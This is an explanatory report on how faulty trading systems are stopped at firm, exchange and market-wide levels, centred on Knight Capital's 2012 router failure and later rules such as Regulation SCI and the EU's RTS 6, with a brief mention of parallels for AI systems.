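# Stopping a faulty trading system: firm, exchange and market-wide halts after the Knight Capital failure, and their AI counterparts

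## How an order reaches the market and who can stop it

Trading in US shares runs largely on software. Programs at brokerage firms determine when and where to send orders, programs at exchanges match buyers with sellers, and a trade can finish in a fraction of a second without human involvement. A fault in one of these programs can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, so firms, exchanges and regulators have built ways to stop trades at several levels, from a check that blocks one bad order to a halt across the entire market.

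The best-known failure of these safeguards came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A faulty order router at the firm bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, later settled a case against the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million. People who build or oversee AI systems now face similar questions about who can halt a faulty system and what harm remains after it stops.

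### From the customer to the router

Suppose a customer of a retail broker enters an order to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each. Her broker can refuse it, for example if she lacks the money or has typed a price far from the market. An order is easiest to stop at this point because there is no trade to undo.

Retail brokers often pass such orders to another firm instead of an exchange, and an exchange cannot stop an order that never reaches it. AP (2013) reported that TD Ameritrade and E-Trade were among the brokers that sent theirs to Knight. A firm in Knight's place can fill the order from its own stock of shares or look for a seller elsewhere. In his opening statement in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013), Senator Jack Reed counted the places where shares traded in 2012: 13 registered exchanges, nearly 40 alternative trading systems (private venues,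 some of which display no prices) and more than 200 brokers that filled orders in-house. Joseph Mecane of NYSE Euronext, an exchange company with an obvious interest in the matter, told the same hearing that 40% of the volume in more than 3,000 securities traded away from the exchanges.

A program called the router chooses among these venues. Since 2007 an SEC regulation has required firms to send orders to the venue with the best price, so the law partly determines the choice. Traders call the customer's 1,000-share order the parent order. The router splits it into smaller child orders. It might send 400 shares to one exchange, 300 to another and 300 to a private venue, depending on how many shares each offers. It must also count the shares bought, so that it stops sending child orders once the customer has her 1,000. Knight's router failed to keep this count, and 212 parent orders led to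 more than 4 million executions.

A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order must pass before it reaches a venue. A firm can place one before or after the router. A check before the router tests only parent orders, and Knight's 212 parent orders were small retail orders with nothing wrong in them. To catch a router sending too many orders, a firm needs a check after the router that compares the child orders going out with the parent orders that came in. Knight had several checks at earlier points, but the SEC found no adequate one after the router.

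If the checks miss the fault, the firm can use a kill switch, which cancels its open orders, blocks new ones, or does both.

### From the trading venue to the clearing house

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the SEC's counterpart for futures, describes the parts of an electronic venue in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013). Firms connect to a front end, a matching engine pairs buy and sell orders, and a back end sends market data to everyone. Stock exchanges work in much the same way.

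At the front end, the exchange can reject an order as it arrives or disconnect the firm to stop further orders. Unmatched orders wait in the matching engine as open orders, which either the firm or the exchange can cancel. The exchange can also stop matching orders in a stock for every firm, which is called a trading halt. Disconnecting a firm harms fewer uninvolved traders than a halt, but it works only at the venue that does it. If one exchange had disconnected Knight on 1 August, Knight's router could have kept sending orders to all the others.

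The Industry Working Group (2012), a body of exchanges, brokers, investors and clearing organisations formed after Knight's failure, noted that most venues offer firms drop copies, which are second records of their trades sent by a separate path from their orders. A firm that compares drop copies with its own books can find out what it has bought even when its trading system is faulty.

Once the matching engine has paired the customer's order for 400 shares with a seller, the price goes out on the public feed, which combines data from all the exchanges. A fault at one firm then affects others, because their programs trade on the prices they receive. The feed also carries the instruction to halt a stock. Under an exchange rule that the Federal Register (2012) reprinted two days after Knight's failure, the stock's primary listing exchange issues the pause, the feed's operator passes it on,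 and the other exchanges then pause the stock too. If the primary exchange has not resumed trading after ten minutes, the others may resume without it. A fault in the feed can also disrupt trading. In August 2013, according to the CFTC, faults in the systems that send out quotes helped disrupt trading on Nasdaq for three hours.

The last stop is the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller until the trade settles. For US shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). It receives trades from across the market, so it can work out a firm's total trading better than any single exchange can. In 2012 it often received them late. The Industry Working Group explained that some firms held back their trade data until late in the day to offset purchases against sales first, and that this limited NSCC's ability to monitor their exposure while the market was open. NSCC's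 guarantee that a trade would complete took effect only at midnight on the day after the trade. NSCC had asked the SEC in 2006 to approve near-immediate reporting and in 2008 to approve an earlier guarantee, and both requests were still under review in September 2012. A clearing house cannot refuse an order that has already traded, but it can demand more collateral from the firm or, as a last resort, stop clearing for it.

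### Orders and positions

All of the stops above, except the clearing house's, act on orders, but a firm's losses come from its position, the shares it holds or owes after its trades.

Suppose the router buys 5,000 shares for the customer who ordered 1,000. She takes her 1,000 and the firm is left with 4,000, worth $80,000 at $20 each. Even if the firm cancels all its open orders, it will still own those 4,000 shares, and it will lose $4,000 if the price falls by a dollar. If the router had instead sold 4,000 shares too many, the firm would be short, meaning it would owe shares it did not have and would have to buy them at the market price. A short position is more dangerous in one respect, because a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

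When Knight's router stopped, the firm was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. A general rise or fall in the market would have hurt it fairly little, since gains on one side would have offset much of the loss on the other. The danger was that the stocks it had bought would fall and the stocks it had sold would rise, as one would expect once the trading that had moved their prices ended. A 1% move against Knight on both sides would have cost about $66 million.

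To get rid of a position, a firm has to send new orders to trade in the opposite direction. A kill switch that blocks all of a firm's orders also blocks the ones that would reduce its risk, and while an exchange is halting a stock, nobody can sell it there. The only stop that removes a position directly is cancelling the trade. Exchanges allow this for clearly erroneous trades, meaning those at a price very far from a reference price, but the cost falls on the other party, who may have traded in good faith and already acted on the trade.

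### The flash crash of May 2010

Several of the stops that existed in 2012 were responses to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The main US share indices were already down more than 4% that day amid worry about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, valued the contracts at over $4 billion in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010). The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", in the words of the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), so it sold faster as the market became busier. The indices lost a further 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Futures prices recovered after an automatic five-second pause at 2:45:28,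 according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Individual shares fared worse. David Lauer, then a high-frequency trader, recalled in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading* (2012) that his firm pulled out at once because it did not trust its own data. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities, according to the SEC (2010).

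### What was in force on 1 August 2012

Four protections were in place on the morning of Knight's failure, but only the Market Access Rule was aimed at faulty firms rather than faulty prices. The rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to markets to control the orders they send. Brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011 and all of it from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure in August 2012. The rule left each broker to run its own controls. If those controls were poor, the SEC had grounds to penalise the broker afterwards, but the rule provided no second check to stop the broker's orders from reaching the market.

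The second protection was the single-stock circuit breaker, which the SEC (2010) approved five weeks after the flash crash. It began with the S&P 500 and from June 2011 covered all listed US shares. Nasdaq's version, in the Federal Register (2012), paused a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The threshold was 30% for shares outside the main indices and priced at $1 or more. The pause came only after a trade at the threshold, so a single erroneous trade could set it off, as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* acknowledges.

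The breakers also ran only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m. Knight's unwanted position began building when the market opened at 9:30, so for about the first third of the 45 minutes they could not pause trading in any stock.

The older market-wide circuit breakers halted all trading if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 10%, 20% or 30% in a day. They dated from October 1988 and had been triggered once, in 1997, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility* (2012). Even the flash crash had not triggered them, and a fault at one firm was far less likely to.

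Exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' own regulatory body, also had rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades. After the flash crash they added common standards for events involving twenty or more securities. These standards and the single-stock breakers were pilots due to expire on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's failure, but the exchanges and FINRA extended both to 4 February 2013, according to notices in the Federal Register.

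Apart from the Market Access Rule, all of these protections took effect only when a price moved a long way. The Industry Working Group said they worked poorly in August because, although Knight's volume was abnormal, prices "did not dislocate significantly". The single-stock breakers therefore did not halt the trading before it had done serious harm, and the cancelling rules did not allow it to be reversed. This explanation is slightly too simple, because the SEC later counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Some of those moves may have fallen outside the breakers' rules because they came before 9:45, took longer than five minutes, or involved shares with the 30% threshold.

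The SEC had approved two more protections on 31 May 2012, but neither was running yet. Price bands, which prevent a stock from trading outside a moving range, were to replace the single-stock breakers. New market-wide breakers would have lower thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, measured on the S&P 500. Both were due to start on 4 February 2013, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012). The price bands began on 8 April 2013, and the exchanges extended the old single-stock pauses again to fill the gap (Federal Register, 2013). Both measures also responded to prices, and neither plan included mandatory exchange limits on how much any one firm could trade. The Industry Working Group recommended such limits to the SEC only on 28 September 2012, eight weeks after Knight's router had stopped.

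## The Knight Capital failure of 1 August 2012

In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for its router, SMARS, so that its customers could use the Retail Liquidity Program, a system the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to open for filling small investors' orders. SMARS accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, and NYSE planned to start it on 1 August. Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, wrote that NYSE intended the program partly to take business from Knight.

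Most of the detail about what went wrong comes from the SEC's October 2013 settlement order. Knight consented to it without admitting or denying the findings, so the account is the SEC's.

### Old code on the eighth server

SMARS still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The router would run this code if an order arrived with a particular flag set to "yes". A flag here is a setting on an order that determines which code handles it.

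Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight's programmers wanted to use that counter in another application, so they moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was full. Nobody tested Power Peg after the move, and since nobody was using it, the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

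For the new NYSE program, Knight's programmers reused the Power Peg flag. They intended to replace the old code with the new code, so that the flag would start the new function. This was safe only if every server received the change. SMARS ran on eight servers, and from 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. That server kept Power Peg, which would still start when Knight's customers began using the flag.

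Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation, and nobody checked it. The SEC thought that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server and prevented the failure. A retest in 2005 could also have exposed the broken counter. The reused flag is easier to overlook as a cause. If Knight had used a new flag, the old code on the eighth server would not have recognised it, and orders sent there would probably have failed harmlessly.

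### From the first e-mail to the last order

The first warning came an hour and a half before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., SMARS began processing some orders for the new program from customers who wanted to trade before the official open. An internal system then started sending e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 a group of Knight employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The early orders were separate from the 212 that later caused the losses, but the e-mails named the code that was about to fail, and following them up would have given staff a chance to find the missed server. Staff also did not use the e-mails to diagnose the problem after the open.

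When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid succession for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a common and often good response when software fails on the day of a release. But the new code was all that had kept those servers from running Power Peg. As more customer orders arrived with the flag set, they started the same runaway buying and selling on each of the seven.

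The orders stopped about 45 minutes after the open. By then 212 parent orders had produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 executions per parent order and about 1,500 per second. (The SEC (2013) described these as 4 million orders in its press release, but as executions in its formal findings, which put the number of child orders in the "millions".) Knight was left with positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short.

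Trading on this scale moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. These 75 included the 37 already mentioned, whose prices moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, a tiny company, moved the most, from a close of $3.50 the night before to $14.76, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Shares in larger companies moved less. Manitowoc gained 14% and Level 3 Communications lost 15% before the swings narrowed minutes later, according to a Bloomberg report carried by KCUR (2012). Investors trading these shares got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

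*Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam, 2021) measured the effects of a trading glitch at a market-making firm that its abstract does not name. The broker Themis Trading, discussing a related paper by Saglam, identified the event as Knight's. During the glitch, stocks in which the firm built up large long positions rose by about 4%, and those in which it built up large short positions fell by about as much. Prices took a day to return to normal, but large institutions paid more to trade for over a week, well after the faulty orders had stopped.

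### Why the people watching did not stop it

From the opening of the market, senior people at Knight could see the position growing in the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, meaning its long and short holdings added together. The gross position ended at about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second, and at a tenth of that rate in less than ten seconds.

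Knight had not connected the 33 Account's limit to any automatic control, so nothing happened when the account passed it. A person had to notice the breach and act on it. The main monitoring screen, PMON, displayed positions only after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. During busy periods it also lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Because the 33 Account collected trades from several sources, staff who saw its position growing could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

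Knight's other limits did not stop the orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count open orders, and the firm had no overall capital limit that would automatically block new orders. Knight capped the price of each parent order at 9.5% from the best price in the market, and the cap carried over to the child orders. But it did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the open and intended them for the opening auction. It also would not have blocked orders in a stock whose price moved by less than 9.5%.

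The SEC noted that one of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown, which halted certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had no equivalent for SMARS, its order router, even though every order SMARS sent could commit the firm's money.

Knight also had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault. The SEC concluded that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, the team tried to repair the router while it kept trading, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

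Several market insiders said in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012) that executives typically have a simple command to halt trading at once. David Lauer, the former high-frequency trader whose firm had pulled out of the market during the flash crash, said he would have been surprised if the faulty trading had lasted even a minute or two. Howard Tai of the research firm Aite Group said that every firm he had worked for had several warning signals and, as a last resort, an automatic kill switch that stopped trading.

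Knight had a partial excuse because it was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Bernard Donefer of Baruch College pointed out in Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) that such firms cannot leave the market whenever they feel uneasy. A high-frequency trader with no duty to keep trading can stop for a while. This may explain a brief hesitation at Knight but not a long one, because the duty does not hold when there is a major error, and by the third minute there plainly was one. It remains unclear whether Knight had a manual way to cut off SMARS that nobody used, or had none. The SEC found only that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS in response to its own abnormal activity.

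### What NYSE saw and when it called

The faulty trading was large enough to show up in NYSE's total volume. Silver-Greenberg and her colleagues compared the exchange's volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. It was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater, and by 10:15 trading was close to normal again. A peak nearly half an hour into the failure would fit a second wave of orders from the seven good servers after the new code was removed from them, but that is only an inference, because the SEC did not say when the code was removed.

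Duncan Niederauer, NYSE's chief executive, said that the exchange had noticed the problem and contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. He had an interest in showing that his exchange had been alert, but other accounts support him. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the morning's events, put the call at about 9:35, in a passage reposted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight employees and the exchange also told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that people at both organisations had sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers in the first minutes. Knight therefore had an outside warning about 40 minutes before the trading stopped. The Journal reported that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem in their systems, and that NYSE called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

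The accounts differ on who finally stopped the trading. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders and did not mention an exchange disconnecting it. Knight, in its statements, referred only to the removal of the software. The Journal's version relies on unnamed sources but is specific, and it and the SEC's version could both be true if NYSE cut its own connection at about the time Knight shut the router down. In a quarterly filing that Mondo Visione quoted in *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight described the fault as limited to the routing of certain stocks to NYSE. If that is right, NYSE alone could have ended most of the trading, but the SEC referred more vaguely to "certain trading centers".

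Before that decision, NYSE and the other exchanges did little to restrain Knight's trading. The single-stock circuit breakers paused trading in five stocks: Corelogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp (Daily Maverick, 2012). NYSE reviewed trading in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, called the event unacceptable but said that the circuit breakers and the rules on cancelling trades had helped to limit its impact (statement republished by the law firm CMS, 2012). They may have limited it for other investors in those few stocks, but they made little difference to Knight, which had traded in 154.

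### Selling the position and saving the firm

Once the orders stopped, Knight still had to close its position. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced on 2 August that it had traded out of the entire position at a loss of about $440 million before tax. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. The loss was between 6% and 7% of the gross position, more than the roughly 4% by which the glitch moved prices in the academic study. A hurried sale at a discount would account for at least some of the difference, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 4% is an average across stocks.

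Knight later raised its estimate of the cost to $461.1 million, including related expenses, in its third-quarter results (*Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, 2012). This is why some accounts give $440 million and others more than $460 million. Knight's pre-tax profit for 2011 was $187 million (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-K*), so 45 minutes of faulty trading cost it about two and a half years of profit at that rate.

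Knight soon lost customers as well as money. TD Ameritrade, Vanguard and Fidelity were among the clients that stopped sending it orders, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Knight's shares fell 32% on Wednesday 1 August and another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58, as The New York Times reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). On Friday the firm found emergency financing to keep it going until Monday. TD Ameritrade and Scottrade resumed sending it orders, and its shares recovered to $4.05.

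On Monday 6 August a group of investors put $400 million into Knight. According to The Trade, the investment bank Jefferies led the group, which included GETCO, a rival high-frequency trading firm. The investors received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company, which would leave existing shareholders with about a quarter. They paid the equivalent of $1.50 per ordinary share, well under half of Friday's closing price. Knight said in its quarterly filing that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business.

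On the same day, NYSE temporarily transferred Knight's duties as designated market maker, the firm responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks, to GETCO. The transfer covered about 524 securities on NYSE Euronext's main exchange and 156 on a sister exchange (NYSE Euronext, 2012). Although the fault was over, GETCO had to take on part of Knight's ordinary work while Knight secured funding.

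Knight and GETCO, which had outbid another trading firm, Virtu, announced a merger on 19 December 2012. FX Markets valued the deal at roughly $1.4 billion in *Knight Capital and Getco merger to close in Q2*. The merger closed on 1 July 2013 and created a new company, KCG Holdings.

### The SEC's findings and penalty

The SEC announced its settlement with Knight on 16 October 2013. It was the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which required Knight to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond its capital limits. The SEC found that Knight broke the rule from July 2011 until the day of the failure.

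For most of that time Knight believed it was complying. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule came into force and concluded that they were sufficient. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Later reviews had the same gaps, and staff first had to spend considerable time correcting an incomplete written description of the controls. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

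Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using made-up data from a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems to quote prices in the real market on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, which seems fair, since none of the three fixes would have affected SMARS.

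Knight also broke the rules on short selling. Many of its unintended sales were short sales, which a broker must mark as such and may make only if it has borrowed the shares or has good reason to think it can. Knight marked them as ordinary sales and had arranged no borrowing. The SEC also found that the loss had caused "significant net capital problems", meaning trouble with the minimum financial cushion a broker must hold. Knight had told investors in August 2012 that its brokerage subsidiaries had complied with their capital requirements at all times. The SEC did not explain how serious the problems were, so it is hard to tell how far the two statements conflict.

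Knight agreed to a censure and a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what the failure had cost it. It also had to pay for an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers and responded to incidents. The review included checking whether Knight's firm-wide capital limits were connected to its order entry, so that a breach would automatically block new orders.

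## Testing and releasing trading software

Knight's failure began with a mistake in installing software, and in 2012 US rules gave brokers little direction on how to avoid one. The Market Access Rule gave little detail on how to test new code or confirm that it had reached every server. The SEC inspected exchanges' technology under a programme that lacked the force of law. On 3 August 2012, two days after the failure, SEC chair Mary Schapiro announced that she had told her staff to draft binding rules. These became Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in November 2014. Although Knight's failure helped bring it about, the regulation does not cover brokers like Knight.

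### What Regulation SCI requires

The regulation covers "SCI entities", which are mostly organisations that the rest of the market depends on. They include the exchanges, FINRA, clearing houses such as NSCC, and the companies that run the public price feeds, according to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations. Large alternative trading systems also qualify, for example those that handle at least 1% of the dollar volume in listed US shares in four of the previous six months. The SEC's (2015) reasons for the rule included recent systems problems at exchanges and concern about "single points of failure", parts of the market that have no ready substitute. SCI entities had to comply from 3 November 2015, according to TechTarget's *Regulation SCI*.

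The regulation applies to three kinds of problem, which it calls SCI events. A systems disruption stops a system or seriously degrades it. A systems intrusion is unauthorised entry into a system. A systems compliance issue occurs when a system operates in a way that breaks the law or the organisation's own rules. An exchange whose software fills orders in the wrong sequence therefore has an SCI event even if nothing has crashed.

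The table gives the main duties and deadlines, from eCFR's *Obligations related to SCI events* and Deloitte's *Regulation SCI*, a reprint of the rules.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Test changes to systems | Before the change goes live |
| Begin corrective action | As soon as a responsible manager has reasonable grounds to think an SCI event has occurred |
| Notify the SEC | Immediately, from the same moment |
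| Send the SEC a written description | Within 24 hours |
| Tell affected members, or all members if the event is major | Promptly |
| Send the SEC a final report | Within five business days of resolving the event and closing the investigation, with an interim report if that takes more than 30 days |
| Report material system changes to the SEC | Every quarter |
| Test backup plans together with key members | At least every 12 months |
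| Review compliance, then report to senior management, the board and the SEC | At least once a year |

The deadlines for reporting an event start when a responsible manager has grounds to think it has happened, so an organisation that fails to notice a fault is not late in reporting it. Organisations do not have to report events with little or no impact immediately, but they keep a record of them and send the SEC a quarterly summary of the minor disruptions and intrusions.

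The regulation also classes the systems that carry out trading halts as critical and requires their operators to plan to restore them within two hours of a wide-scale disruption.

### The opening that NYSE missed

In January 2023, NYSE failed to open most of its stocks properly. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to the night before. The exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings.

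NYSE normally opens each of its listed stocks with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and sets a single starting price. On the evening of 23 January, staff switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they ran the shutdown commands on the main system, which was already off, so the backup stayed on. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check of the backup failed, partly because the backup was still on and partly because of unfinished hardware work. Staff attributed the failure to the hardware work alone and manually marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.

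Shortly after midnight the main system started as well, and both systems tried to connect to the public feed. The backup connected first for 2,824 of the 3,421 NYSE-listed stocks and sent leftover quotes with a price of zero. Another NYSE system, which handled incoming market data, therefore recorded those stocks as already opened. Staff then realised that both systems were running, and at 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the main system, which cleared its records. But nobody had corrected the data system, and it sent the false information back to the main system.

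At 9:30 a.m. on 24 January the main system therefore skipped the auctions for those 2,824 stocks and went straight to continuous trading. Some first trades were at prices far from those elsewhere in the market. Trading pauses began almost immediately in 84 stocks, and the failure led to thousands of cancelled trades.

At 9:48 NYSE told the market that all systems were operational. An SEC official contacted the exchange two minutes later to ask about the pauses, before anyone at NYSE knew the cause. NYSE staff discovered at about 10:09 that some auctions had not taken place, and the exchange notified the SEC at 10:19 and its members at 10:21. The SEC found that NYSE had no written procedure for monitoring whether its auctions had run, and that it had broken its own rules by not holding them. The SEC did not fault the speed of the notice.

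The SEC issued its order on 6 March 2026, more than three years after the failure. NYSE agreed to pay $9 million (Bloomberg, *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil*, 2026). Its parent company, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), said that NYSE had promptly compensated those affected and that the problem had not recurred.

NYSE had been under Regulation SCI for more than seven years by then, and its staff still made mistakes much like Knight's. They left one system in the wrong state, dismissed a warning about it, and then fixed only part of the problem. The regulation cannot prevent every such mistake, but it let the SEC penalise the missing monitoring.

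The SEC has also enforced the deadline for notice strictly. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Intercontinental Exchange Inc* (2024), ICE found malicious code on 16 April 2021 on a device that let employees connect to its network remotely. Its security team did not tell the legal and compliance staff of its subsidiaries until 20 April, after concluding that the intruder had got no further than the device. The subsidiaries, which included NYSE, then classed the event as minor and left it for their next quarterly summary. In the SEC's view, they should have notified the SEC immediately on 16 April because they had not yet established that the event was minor.

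The SEC (2024) announced on 22 May 2024 that ICE had agreed to pay $10 million, which is $1 million more than NYSE later paid for missing 2,824 auctions. A statement on the SEC's website, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, called the penalty "an overreaction" to a single minor incident.

### Why brokers remain outside

Regulation SCI covers order-routing systems only if they belong to an SCI entity, such as an exchange. If an exchange had owned SMARS, it would have had to test each change before release and notify the SEC of the failure immediately. Knight was a broker, and the regulation covers a broker only if it operates a large alternative trading system. Even then, the duties apply only to that trading system.

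There is a reasonable case for this boundary. When a broker's systems fail, its customers can usually go elsewhere, as Vanguard and Fidelity did in August 2012, but nobody else could easily have run NYSE's opening auctions on the morning it missed them. The Market Access Rule also already covers brokers with direct access to exchanges.

But a substitute helps only when a firm stops working, and Knight caused its damage by trading far too much. Size is also a poor guide to who is covered. The new rules would not cover the firm formed when Knight and GETCO merged in 2013, which was the designated market maker for as much as a third of trading on NYSE, but they would cover a small exchange with 0.4% of US share trading. The Market Access Rule does not fully close the gap because it mainly covers order limits and compliance with trading rules.

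The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023), published on 14 April, proposed widening the definition of an SCI entity. The rules would have covered large brokers and some other organisations, such as the repositories that hold data on certain swaps, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Looks to Overhaul Regs SCI, SP*. SCI entities would also have had to keep an inventory of their systems and oversee outside suppliers such as cloud companies.

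The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, with Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce voting against it. Uyeda objected that the duty to report cyber incidents overlapped with other rules, and that firms might worry more about reporting a breach on time than about dealing with it. The ICE case lends this some support, since the company's security team spent four days examining the breach before telling compliance staff. But the objection concerns reporting, and the duty that matters most for a failure like Knight's is testing changes before release. The SEC could in principle have extended that duty to brokers without the reporting deadlines.

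The SEC withdrew the Regulation SCI proposal on 12 June 2025. LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025) lists it among the withdrawn proposals, which the law firm Dorsey counted as 14. Dorsey noted that the SEC gave no reason and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to regulate in any of these areas again. As of 8 September 2026, the SEC had not issued a new proposal for Regulation SCI, and its list of the year's rulemakings contained nothing on the subject. A US broker like Knight is therefore still outside the regulation in autumn 2026.

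### The European duties on trading firms

The European Union imposes testing rules directly on trading firms through RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). RTS 6 supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It covers programs that decide what to buy or sell and programs that, like SMARS, carry out such decisions by sending orders to venues.

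RTS 6 sets duties for each stage of a trading program's life. Before releasing or substantially updating a program, a firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it. The method must ensure that the program "does not behave in an unintended manner". The firm must run the tests in an environment separate from its live systems.

The firm must also run conformance tests, which check that the program works properly with the venue's systems. An exchange member must run them before a release or material update, and again whenever the exchange materially changes its systems.

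Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the release. The firm must set limits in advance on the number of securities the program trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions, and on the number of venues it uses. The Commission's explanatory text calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring when a program is released, so that it trades on a small scale at first.

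A person chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live systems before the firm makes it. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Each year the firm must assess its systems, controls and approval procedures and write a validation report. Internal auditors, where the firm has them, must audit the report, senior management must approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies.

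The annual assessment includes stress tests at twice the firm's highest message volume and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months.

### How far these duties address Knight's mistakes

In 2005 Knight moved the counter that determined when Power Peg stopped and did not retest the code. RTS 6 would have required tests after a substantial update, and Regulation SCI requires an SCI entity to test any change to its systems. Tests under either rule would have exposed the fault if they had included Power Peg, but they might well have left it out because Knight had stopped using it two years earlier. The yearly self-assessments would have given Knight several more chances to find the fault, but only if the reviewers had looked at unused code. The testing and release duties in RTS 6 do not require a firm to delete such code.

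In a review like the one RTS 6 requires before a change, a reviewer who knew the flag's history could have objected to reusing it. Testing was less likely to help, because the new code worked and would probably have been installed correctly on a test system. A conformance test with NYSE would probably have passed for the same reason.

The missed server is the hardest mistake to match to a duty. RTS 6 requires firms to review a change beforehand and keep a record of it, but it does not specifically require anyone to check afterwards that the change has reached every machine. The second technician whom the SEC thought Knight should have used would have been a more direct safeguard. Knight released its code a few servers at a time, but the eighth server gave little sign of a fault until customers started using the flag on 1 August.

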